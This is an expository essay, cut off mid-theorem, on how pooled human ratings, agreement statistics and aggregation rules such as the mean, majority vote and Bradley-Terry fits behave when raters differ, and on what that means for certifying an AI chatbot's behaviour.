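# Can pooled human ratings certify AI behaviour? The assumptions about raters

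## From human ratings to a certificate

Developers and testers of AI systems often measure how a system behaves by asking people to judge its outputs, because there is no answer key for whether a reply is kind, misleading or dangerous. A company recruits raters, gives them instructions and combines their judgements into one figure. Developers use these figures to compare systems and train new ones. The figures can also back a formal claim that a system is fit for some use, but that claim is harder to support when the raters differ in ways that nobody recorded.

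Suppose an auditor must decide from 5,000 ratings whether a chatbot's answers to distressed users are acceptable. The developer picked 500 of these answers, and 250 raters hired online each scored 20 of them from 1 (harmful) to 5 (very good). Each answer received ten scores, and the overall average is 4.26. The file shows which answer each score belongs to but nothing about the person who gave it.

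Each score is a rating, one person's judgement of one output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe two common forms in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A scale rating gives a single output a value, which may be a number or a yes or no. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Comparisons rank outputs but don't measure how good they are, so a chatbot can beat a worse chatbot every time and still give dangerous answers.

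A pooled score is a single number or ranking computed from many people's ratings without regard to who gave them. For scale ratings, it is usually an average. For comparisons, analysts often fit the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a single strength for each system from the wins and losses.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates measurement, evaluation and claim, terms drawn from the study of educational and psychological tests. Measurement assigns a value to some property of a system, here the 4.26. Evaluation interprets that value in context. In this case, the raters on the whole thought well of the chatbot's answers. A claim asserts or decides something about the system, such as that it is ready for the public. In the paper's example, which is close to the auditor's, a count of harmful outputs in high-stakes medical conversations may or may not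 justify calling a system ready for deployment, depending on whether the count captures the range of possible harms.

An audit is an outside check on claims of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of the most advanced systems as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. A certificate is an auditor's or authority's formal statement that a system meets a stated requirement. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) cites the standards vocabulary, which defines certification as "third-party attestation". IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, notes that an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

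### Why a leaderboard asks for less

A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks, the standard tests behind leaderboards, inform minimum thresholds but rarely define "adequate" performance for a given policy context. This hardly matters for a ranking. If every rater scores every system one point too high, the order stays the same. But the same error would lift a chatbot from 3.6 to 4.6, which is above a pass mark of 4.

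A certificate therefore needs a defensible threshold and a stated population. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for measurement tasks, which is to measure the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the auditor, that might be the share of acceptable answers among all the answers the chatbot will give to distressed users. Human ratings add another population, the people whose judgements or interests the certificate is meant to represent (the target population). The template does not by itself specify who they are.

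Errors also do more harm in certification than on a leaderboard. A wrong ranking may mislead a buyer, but a wrong pass exposes people in crisis to harmful replies, and a wrong fail may withhold help from them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that measurements used for high-stakes purposes should meet a higher standard of evidence.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

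Turning 5,000 ratings into a verdict takes five steps: somebody defines the criterion, raters apply it, an analyst pools the ratings, the auditor generalises the result to a population and to future outputs, and the auditor declares a pass or a fail. This breakdown follows the argument-based approach of Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, which *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies to AI. In this approach, validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of the scores rather than to the test itself. The evaluator writes out that interpretation and use as a sequence of inferences, each with its own support.

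**Defining the criterion.** "Acceptable" is what Salaudeen and colleagues call a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. Wallach and colleagues describe narrowing such a quality to an explicit definition, then tying the definition to things an observer can find in the output. For the chatbot, these might be that the answer acknowledges the distress and names a way to reach a human being. A definition can miss something important. In one example from Wallach and colleagues, a list of linguistic patterns for detecting text that demeans social groups left out common slurs. They also report that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, give only high-level definitions, so crowdworkers must rely on their own, possibly contradictory ideas about, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

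The choice of raters affects the result, because crisis counsellors, people who have been through a crisis and workers on an online platform may all read the same reply differently. Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in ratings: genuine differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of making a rater choose one option when several seem reasonable. Forced choice can reverse the majority even when raters' views of the answer stay the same. Suppose 30% of raters find only "acceptable" reasonable, 30% find only "unacceptable" reasonable, and 40% could defend either. If four in five of that last group tick "acceptable", the total is 62% in favour. If one in five does, it is 38%.

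**Pooling.** An average doesn't show how the scores were distributed. The auditor's 4.26 could come from 500 answers of similar quality, or from 460 that average 4.5 and 40 that average 1.5, in which case 8% of the sampled answers were bad. The same information is lost within a single answer, where ten scores of 3 have the same mean as five 1s and five 5s. Reynolds concludes that the original report has to preserve whatever detail a later claim will need, because nobody can recover it from the mean.

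**Generalising.** The ratings cover 500 past answers and come from 250 hired people, but the certificate covers answers the chatbot has not yet given and, presumably, people other than those 250. Whether the ratings generalise this far depends largely on how the developer drew both samples, and the usual practice in AI testing is not reassuring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also reports that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, taking the cases that are easiest to get. Even a good sample may become less representative over time, since the developer may update the model and users may bring different problems. Raters reading a transcript are also in a different situation from the user who wrote to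 the chatbot with a problem.

**Declaring a pass or fail.** The pass mark turns a graded result into a yes or a no. Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff "a policy determination". They cite Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, whose creators used a cutoff of one half to class comments as toxic. The ratings themselves don't determine that cutoff. An auditor concerned about suicidal users might fail an answer if even one rater in ten sees harm in it. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold does not fit the setting or the real consequences of a wrong classification.

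Good evidence for each step may still not support the whole argument, because the conclusion of one study has to be the premise that the next step requires. Reynolds gives an example from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The chatbot's developer could have the same problem. It might show that raters approve of the transcripts and, in a separate study, that users come back the following week. Both findings could be sound without showing that an answer raters approve of helps a distressed person. Reynolds grants that Kane's framework already covers this in principle. The practical difficulty is that different organisations produce the studies, and someone assembles them into an argument afterwards.

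### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings, or ratings by different people, agree. Validity is how well the evidence supports the particular claim drawn from the ratings. Suppose all 250 raters like warm, fluent answers and none of them notices that the chatbot never mentions a crisis line. Their scores will agree closely, and the certificate will be wrong. Caban (2026) makes this point in *Measurement Without Validity*, writing that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion" about raters who score an AI agent's conversations with badly simulated users.

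*EvalSafetyGap* repeats the textbook position that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. It is clearly not sufficient. It is necessary where there is one right score that raters are trying to hit, but that claim is less secure where they disagree for good reasons. If half the target population finds a reply comforting, half finds it patronising, and everyone would give the same judgement again next week, then each person is perfectly reliable but agreement between people is poor. This persistent disagreement weakens the case for summing up the reply in one number, but it is also a true finding about the reply, which an auditor would lose by training the raters until they agreed.

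### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. This percentage can be high by chance alone when one verdict is common. Suppose two counsellors each call 90% of the answers acceptable, and they agree on 85% of the answers. If they had assigned their verdicts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

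Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst can choose how to weight disagreements, so that a 1 against a 5 counts for more than a 4 against a 5. The intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. Its absolute-agreement form, which Caban recommends for continuous scores from two fixed raters, is lower when one rater always scores a point below the other. A consistency form is unaffected by that gap, which is tolerable for a ranking but risky with a fixed pass mark.

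| Statistic | Suited to | 1 | 0 | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two fixed raters who both put every output into a category | They agree on every output | They agree as often as chance would produce | They agree less often than chance would produce, for instance because one has the scale upside down |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, changing raters, missing ratings, any type of scale | No disagreement at all | Disagreement is as large as a random shuffle of the scores would give | Disagreement is larger than a random shuffle would give |
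| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | All variation comes from differences between outputs | Differences between outputs account for none of the variation | Scores for the same output differ more than scores for different outputs; often a chance result when the true value is near 0 |

With ten scores per answer from a changing set of raters on an ordered scale, the auditor should use Krippendorff's alpha. Cohen's kappa does not fit because its correction for chance assumes the same two raters throughout. The right threshold for alpha is less settled. Caban proposes at least 0.70 for safety scoring and at least 0.80 where scores decide deployment or compliance. These are one author's proposals, but he rightly notes that the popular labels for kappa ("moderate" above 0.41, "substantial" above 0.61) come from behavioural science and have no special authority here. Of the 55 papers on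 evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement statistic to compare with any threshold. He selected the papers by hand, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field.

All of these statistics depend on how much the outputs vary, so a low value does not prove that the raters were careless. If the chatbot had given 500 almost equally good answers, nearly all the remaining variation in scores would come from the raters, and the intraclass correlation would be near zero even if no two scores for an answer were more than a point apart.

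### Hidden context

Disagreements often arise because a fact is missing from the file. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects people's judgements but is absent from the data available to the analyst or the learning algorithm. They study chatbots trained on human preferences, and their example is an assistant that helps American pupils apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which supports low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

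Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility for an output *a* as *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context. The chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is the share of *z* values, weighted by how common they are, for which *u*(*a*, *z*) exceeds *u*(*b*, *z*), with ties counting as half. If 80% of customers are well off and income alone decides the choice, the pooled data show an 80% preference for leaving the grant out, with no record of income. They prove that the standard method of learning from such comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, their average rate of winning against the alternatives.

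The auditor's file could contain hidden context from several sources. Raters may have different preferences. Someone who has lived through a suicidal episode may want a direct question about safety, while another rater wants gentle reassurance. Raters may also read the instructions differently, so that "acceptable" means harmless to one and as good as a counsellor's reply to another. The developer may have merged two rounds of rating that had different objectives. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data, for instance, contain one set of comparisons made for helpfulness and another made for harmlessness, and combining them hides the objective behind each comparison. Finally, one person can be inconsistent, scoring the same reply 4 in the morning and 2 when tired. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent this inconsistency as random noise added to a stable underlying utility.

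These causes of disagreement have different remedies. Clearer instructions can reduce differences in interpretation, separate files can keep objectives apart, and more ratings average out a tired rater's mistakes. None of these will remove disagreement between people who want different things from the same reply. An alpha of 0.4 in the auditor's file could come from any or all of these causes.

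## What a pooled score computes when raters differ

Suppose all the disagreement left in the auditor's file is between people who want different things from the same reply. An analyst can still pool their ratings, and most use the mean of scale ratings, the majority label, or a Bradley-Terry fit to pairwise comparisons. These rules would all produce the same order if raters shared one view of the answers, but here they estimate different quantities and can put different answers first.

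In *u*(*a*, *z*), a rater's utility for an output *a*, the hidden context *z* is from here on mostly just the rater's identity.

### The mean and the majority label

If raters report their utilities as ratings, the average of many ratings of *a* approaches the expected utility, which is the average of *u*(*a*, *z*) over the population of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the same for a model that learns to predict ratings by least squares. The model's loss for each output is the average squared gap between its prediction and the raters' utilities, which is smallest when the prediction equals the average utility. Hidden differences between raters therefore don't bias the mean as an estimate of the average opinion, even if nobody holds that opinion.

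On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater who thinks a reply could get somebody killed cannot go below 1, and a rater who merely thinks it very poor may also give it a 1. The mean then averages utilities that the scale has compressed, most of all for the people with the most at stake.

The majority label is the verdict given by the most raters. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes it as the most common way of pooling labels in traditional machine learning, usually stored as a 0 or a 1. When raters have different utilities, a majority label of "acceptable" means only that more than half of them place the answer above their own threshold. It doesn't show how far above, or how many raters disagree. Suppose 30% of raters see harm in every one of the chatbot's 500 answers and 70% see none. With enough raters per answer, all 500 get the label "acceptable", so the pass rate is 100%, while the mean of the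 same yes-or-no verdicts is 70%.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single strength *s*. An option can be one answer or, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, point out, the whole language model that wrote it. The chance that *a* beats *b* is

P(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*s*(*a*)) / [exp(*s*(*a*)) + exp(*s*(*b*))]

Equal strengths mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction, and a fitted strength has no pass mark of its own. To set one, an auditor would need to include a reference system whose quality is already known.

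The analyst fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes this as the common approach on current leaderboards. On Arena, one such leaderboard, people enter a prompt, see replies from two models, and vote for a winner, a tie or "both bad". *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) drops the "both bad" votes before fitting the model. A ranking can be computed without them, but an auditor checking a minimum standard would want to look at those votes first.

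If all raters share the same utilities and choose with the randomness the formula describes, the strengths estimate those utilities, up to a constant. The formula is usually wrong for a mixed population. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if every person follows a Bradley-Terry model, there may be no single Bradley-Terry model that fits the group. The software still returns strengths, and the Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that these rank the options by average win rate, given unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs.

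The shortest proof is in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Imagine the analyst nudging the strength of one option *a* up or down while looking for the best fit. The fit improves as long as the model predicts fewer wins for *a* than the data contain, and gets worse once it predicts more. At the best fit the two are equal, for every option:

observed average win rate of *a* = average, over all opponents *b*, of the predicted chance that *a* beats *b*

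With the fitted strengths of the field held fixed, let *f*(*t*) be the average win rate that the model predicts for an option of strength *t* against that field. The function *f* always rises with *t*. Every option's observed win rate equals *f* of its own strength, so the option with the higher win rate must have the higher strength. The proof does not assume that raters agree. The equation is an old one, which Halpern and colleagues trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that their model had generated the data.

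Analysts often add a small penalty on large strengths, because an option that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite strength. Procaccia and colleagues show that the observed win rate then equals the predicted rate plus a multiple of the strength. Both terms rise with strength, so options with higher win rates still get higher strengths. The fit matches each option's average record, but it may not match any single pairing and can even get the winner of a pairing wrong.

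### Ranks in place of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an identity that makes it easier to compare Borda with the mean:

Borda count of *a* = average, over raters *z*, of *F*(*u*(*a*, *z*)), where *F* depends on *z*

Here *F* converts a rater's utility for an option into its percentile, which is the share of all the options that this rater values less, with ties counting as half. The proof changes the order of two averages. To compute the Borda score of *a*, we find the share of raters who prefer *a* to each opponent, then average over opponents. We get the same score if we first find the share of opponents that each rater values less than *a*, which is *a*'s percentile for that rater, and then average over raters.

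The expected utility is the same average without the conversion, so it adds up utilities, while Borda adds up ranks. A rater who values two options at 0 and 1 influences Borda as much as one who values them at 0 and 1,000. With many options whose values follow a bell curve, *F* is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, so an option's percentile hardly changes when a rater's value for it drops from "very bad" to "catastrophic". Expected utility and Borda can still put the options in the same order, for instance if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option, but the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee it.

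### An answer that a minority badly needs

Suppose raters compare two answers to a distressed user. Answer B is a standard supportive message. Answer A adds a long passage about free emergency care for people without insurance. For 80% of raters the passage is clutter, and they value A at −1. The other 20% need it and value A at +10. All raters value B at 0.

The mean utility of A is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, against 0 for B, so A has the higher mean. But B wins 80% of pairwise comparisons. With only two options, the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces that split exactly and puts B ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This gap would be the same whether the minority valued A at +1 or +1,000, while the mean favours A only if that value is above +4.

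These figures assume that raters always pick the answer they value more. If they instead choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, those who mildly prefer B pick it only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks A. B's share falls to about 58% and the fitted gap to 0.34. The data then reflect some of the minority's strength of feeling, because raters with mild preferences choose less consistently, but not enough to change the winner here.

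Shirali and colleagues give an example closer to a safety audit. Nine in ten raters slightly prefer a reply, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the tenth finds it offensive and values it at −10. The reply's average utility is −0.1, so ranking by the mean would reject it. But even with noisy raters, its Borda count is about 0.53 against 0.47 for the alternative, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first.

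Switching from comparisons to scale ratings does not necessarily fix this. Suppose raters score the two answers to the distressed user from 1 to 5. Everyone gives B a 3, the 80% give A a 2, and the minority gives A a 5. A's mean rating is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, so B wins again with a mean of 3. The theorem about expected utility still holds, but the minority could not report how much the passage was worth to them because the scale stops at 5.

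### A third system can change the winner

The next example needs only rankings, not utilities. An auditor compares three chatbots, and 60% of the raters rank A over B over C, while the other 40% rank B over C over A. Each cell below is the share of raters who prefer the row's chatbot to the column's.

| | against A | against B | against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
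| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest sum and therefore the highest fitted strength. With C set at 0, the fitted strengths are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These strengths imply that B beats A in 58% of comparisons, but in the data A beats B in 60%. If the auditor drops C and refits, A leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

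C decides the contest even though no rater ranks it first. Every rater places C directly below B, as might happen if C were an older version of B from the same developer. B therefore beats C with every rater, while A beats C with only 60% of them, and this difference outweighs A's lead over B. A developer could exploit this by entering a weaker version of its own product.

The order of A and B here violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. The condition requires that the order of two options depend only on how people compare those two. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that on leaderboards that pool results over tasks, the head-to-head majority between two models meets the condition, since adding or removing other models cannot affect it.

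How often C appears also matters. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any sampling of the options, with the Borda count weighting each opponent by how often it appears. In the example, if the auditor draws both members of each pair at random from a pool, B leads once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. This effect persists even with infinitely many votes. Leaderboard analysts do adjust for uneven sampling. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, for example, reweights win counts so that frequent pairings don't dominate. That makes the weights explicit, but somebody still has to choose them and the list of systems.

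Procaccia and colleagues propose a fit that gives less weight to options that closely resemble others. They had language models rate answers to a single prompt, with and without added near-copies, and the standard fit shifted significantly more than theirs. This correction is limited when raters consistently prefer one of two similar options to the other. In the example, if B and C shared one system's weight, C would still have a quarter of the total, and B would still lead.

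Shirali and colleagues found such reversals in calculations based on real survey data. For 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, they estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda rankings under different samplings of the options. The ranking changed in 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed in 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough. Because these are survey answers and calculated comparisons, the 20% does not estimate how often reversals occur in ratings of AI outputs, but it shows that ordinary disagreement can have the pattern that reversals require. Reversals become unlikely when one option is clearly best. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examined whether removing a losing candidate can change the outcome in several collections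 of real rankings. Removing one rarely changed the outcome in figure skating, where there are generally clear winners.

Reducing each comparison to its majority label before fitting also changes the winner in the table. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers do this. The fit then ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first. Two analysts could use the same ratings and software but certify different systems as best because only one of them took this step, and their reports might not mention it.

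The Borda count can go wrong even when the majority and the mean agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with three options, here called P, Q and R. They count an option's comparison with itself as a tie when calculating its average win rate.

| Option | Value to raters | Mean utility | Head-to-head results | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | beats Q 60 to 40, beats R 60 to 40 | 0.57 |
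| Q | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | beats R 90 to 10 | 0.60 |
| R | 2 for everyone | 2 | loses to both | 0.33 |

The majority agrees with the mean on every pair. The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless puts Q first, because of Q's wide margin over R.

### When each rule has a reasonable defence

The majority label makes sense when a question has a right answer, such as whether a response contains a working crisis number, and raters make independent mistakes. If 11 such raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) presents majority voting as an alternative to costly expert labels and sets out the conditions under which it reaches the lowest labelling error that theory allows.

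*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the case for using a voting rule to find the true label depends on an assumed model of raters' errors, and that raters can legitimately disagree on subjective matters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination in data labelling, because it silences minority perspectives on toxicity and safety. This criticism is strongest when the same people dissent each time. Independent mistakes fall on different answers and largely cancel out, but a minority group that sees a harm the others miss will be outvoted on every answer that contains it.

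Borda's main advantage is that it needs no common scale. Nobody has to decide whether one rater's "very bad" equals another's, and a rater cannot gain influence by feeling, or claiming to feel, more strongly. Borda is a scoring rule, meaning that it gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) cites a 1976 proof by Fishburn and Gehrlein that Borda is the only scoring rule that never picks an option that loses to every other option head to head. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, it is also the only one that an analyst can compute from the share of raters preferring each option in each pair, without seeing anyone's full ranking.

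Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and cite the old criticism that the Borda count favours bland options. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with three equal groups of raters judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. An auditor checking a minimum standard might not mind, since a bland answer that most people can accept is close to what such a standard requires.

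Calling it a compromise is too generous in one respect, though, because the reply that a tenth of raters found deeply offensive also had the higher Borda count. A strong objection lowers an option's Borda count only if the objectors have enough other options to rank above it. With only two options, the strongest objection and the mildest preference both count as one lost comparison.

The mean is the natural choice when the size of people's gains and losses should matter, as it usually does with harm. Shirali and colleagues argue for it formally. A person's choices reveal the differences between their utilities but not a zero point, so adding a constant to all of one person's utilities describes the same behaviour. If the pooled ranking must stay the same whatever constant is added for each person, then, under mild technical conditions, the pooling rule has to be a weighted sum of utilities.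 This excludes rules such as ranking options by the utility of the worst-off rater. Equal weights give the mean. Shirali and colleagues hold that any other weights need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

That argument assumes that people's units are comparable. Shirali and colleagues in effect derive the units from how randomly people choose, so someone who picks one answer over another 73% of the time counts as valuing it one unit more. It is a further assumption that this unit means the same amount of welfare for two people, and a consistent rater would count for more than an erratic one with as much at stake. Ratings on a printed scale have a similar problem, since one person's 2 may be another's 3.

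*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures Borda's shortfall for anyone who accepts average utility as the goal. It uses the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a trained model delivers. For the standard training methods based on Bradley-Terry, this ratio can be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. The worst case isn't typical, but this is another result in which the sampling of pairs matters as much as the raters' opinions.

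When scores are averaged, a few extreme raters can decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The numbers in the first example could also describe a case where A assures a frightened user that their doctors are poisoning them. One rater in five is delighted (+10), the rest are mildly put off (−1), and A again wins by 1.2 to 0. The mean is the same whether the minority has a serious need or a harmful enthusiasm, so the auditor has to separate the two in the criterion, for instance by ruling out dangerous medical claims before any scores are averaged.

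A bounded scale limits the damage. With ten scores from 1 to 5 per answer, one rater can shift an answer's mean by at most 0.4. But when raters scored from 1 to 5, the same bound hid how urgently the uninsured minority needed the passage, so one scale cannot give an auditor both full protection against extremists and full attention to urgent needs. The trade-off is sharper with the median. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Majority Judgment, a rule that ranks options by their median grade. In the first example, A's median value is −1 however much the minority needs the passage.

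An auditor who decides that strength of feeling should count must plan for it before collecting data. Comparisons without rater identities cannot in general recover the average utility, however many are collected, so the choice between asking raters for scores and asking them for preferences already limits what the auditor can certify.

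## The homogeneity assumptions each kind of certificate needs

Even when an auditor has asked raters the right kind of question, the step from their ratings to a certificate takes assumptions about the raters themselves. The usual shorthand is rater homogeneity, which treats raters as interchangeable for a given claim, so that their differences count as noise. This shorthand covers at least six separate assumptions, and few claims need all of them in full. It helps to split a rating into parts:

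rating = average view of the output − rater's severity + rater's own reaction to this output + passing error

Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score lower than others, whatever the output. The rater's own reaction is any other difference that, unlike a passing error, would recur if the same person rated the same output again.

### Six assumptions

**Raters read the criterion alike.** This assumption requires every rater to judge the same property of the same thing. Suppose a user sends the chatbot a message full of threats and the chatbot replies calmly. A rater who scores only the reply gives it a 5, a rater who scores the whole exchange gives it a 1, and their average of 3 describes neither the reply nor the exchange. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls this an operational failure, meaning that somebody misunderstood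 the task or carried it out wrongly. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish it from ambiguity in the rules, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a reply may quote such language to educate, and from real differences in values. Differences in values call for deliberation about how to accommodate them, but a majority vote treats them like misunderstandings. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and values overlap, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

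Some raters may have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much a person's ratings vary across prompts about the same kind of harm, and treats high inconsistency as a possible sign of "non-attitudes", answers from people who hold no opinion. But a careful rater will also give different scores to two prompts about weapons if one is more dangerous.

**Raters use the scale alike.** This assumes that two raters who think equally well of an answer give it the same number. If one would give it a 4 and the other a 3, and the lenient rater scores chatbot A while the severe one scores chatbot B, A leads by a point without being any better. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement, a tradition in test design that requires an instrument to work the same way whoever the raters are and whatever they rate. To meet this requirement, the method estimates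 each rater's severity, which a plain average doesn't adjust for.

A study can also avoid the problem by comparing each rater only with themselves. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), ten raters from three groups scored key steps in chemical syntheses, some from the literature and some from a planning system called SynthEx. Some groups were more lenient than others towards both sources, so the paper compares the two sources only within a rater or a group. This method keeps differences in leniency from distorting a comparison, but they still affect whether a score reaches a pass mark.

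**Differences between raters do not depend on which output or system they rate.** A harsh rater is equally harsh on everything. The assumption fails if only chatbot A asks a direct question about suicide, which half the raters welcome and the other half find intrusive. Both halves give chatbot B the same scores but disagree about A, so replacing a few raters would change A's average but not B's.

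**Raters' errors are independent.** One rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If 11 raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 92% of the time. If they all follow the same hint, and the hint is right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more raters who follow it doesn't help.

Such hints are common where people check an AI system's first attempt. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators had a weak tendency to save work by leaving errors in AI-generated labels. Those with a favourable attitude to AI left more errors, although over half the annotators had not answered the attitude survey. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that language models acting as raters may also make correlated errors.

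**The panel represents the target population.** This assumes that the raters' views have the same distribution as those of the people the certificate is meant to cover. Suppose that half of all people who have been through a crisis object to a chatbot's answer, and nobody else does. If people who have been through a crisis make up 10% of an online panel but 50% of the chatbot's users, the panel's objection rate is 5% and the users' is 25%. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 harm ratings of eight AI models that handle text and images, all from native speakers of US English. They acknowledge that perceptions of harm vary across cultures and that their results may not carry over, a problem that the size of the dataset does not reduce.

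**Raters' standards are stable over time.** This assumption means that the same answer would get the same scores next month. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, had two annotators mark passages as annoying or not. One annotator, who labelled two batches on different days, marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. If a rule allowed at most 8%, the papers would have passed on the first batch and failed on the second. Because the passages came in random order, comparisons between kinds of paper are less exposed to this drift than the absolute rates, according to the study.

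Raters' standards can also shift because the outputs change. A 2018 experiment by Levari and colleagues found that as threatening faces became rarer, participants began to call harmless faces threatening. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students decided whether each of 240 statements described mental illness. For about half the students, the share of clear cases fell from a third to about 4%, and their idea of mental illness widened. The effect was small (p = 0.02). A chatbot's raters might likewise grow stricter as its developer removes the worst answers, which would make an improving system appear unchanged.

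Raters might also grow more lenient. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that observers are usually less ready to report a target when targets are rare, and that feedback on each judgement can change the direction of this effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more ready to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more ready when fractures were rare. An auditor therefore can't correct for drift by assuming its direction, and would do better to mix the same reference answers into every batch.

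The study by Ford and colleagues also depends on raters keeping the same standards. They had 17 annotators rate four models and, later, 12 rate the models' successors. For Claude, the share of hostile prompts that drew a harmful response rose from under 3% to about 20%. A stricter second panel could have produced some of that rise, but a uniformly stricter panel should also have raised the figure for Pixtral, which fell from 72% to 50% on prompts with images.

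### When comparisons recover the average view

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons, which cannot recover average utilities in general, do recover their order if raters' differences do not depend on the option in a particular, strict sense. Write *ū*(*a*) for the average utility of option *a* over all raters, and *ε*(*a*) = *u*(*a*, *z*) − *ū*(*a*) for a rater's deviation from it. The theorem has two conditions:

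- The deviations are independent and identically distributed across options. The spread of opinion around the average has the same shape for every option, and a rater's deviation on one option carries no information about their deviation on another.
- For any two options *a* and *b* and any positive number *δ*, however small, the chance that *ε*(*a*) − *ε*(*b*) is at most *δ* is more than one half, while the chance that it is at most 0 is exactly one half. This rules out odd cases in which a small lead in average utility would not change a single choice.

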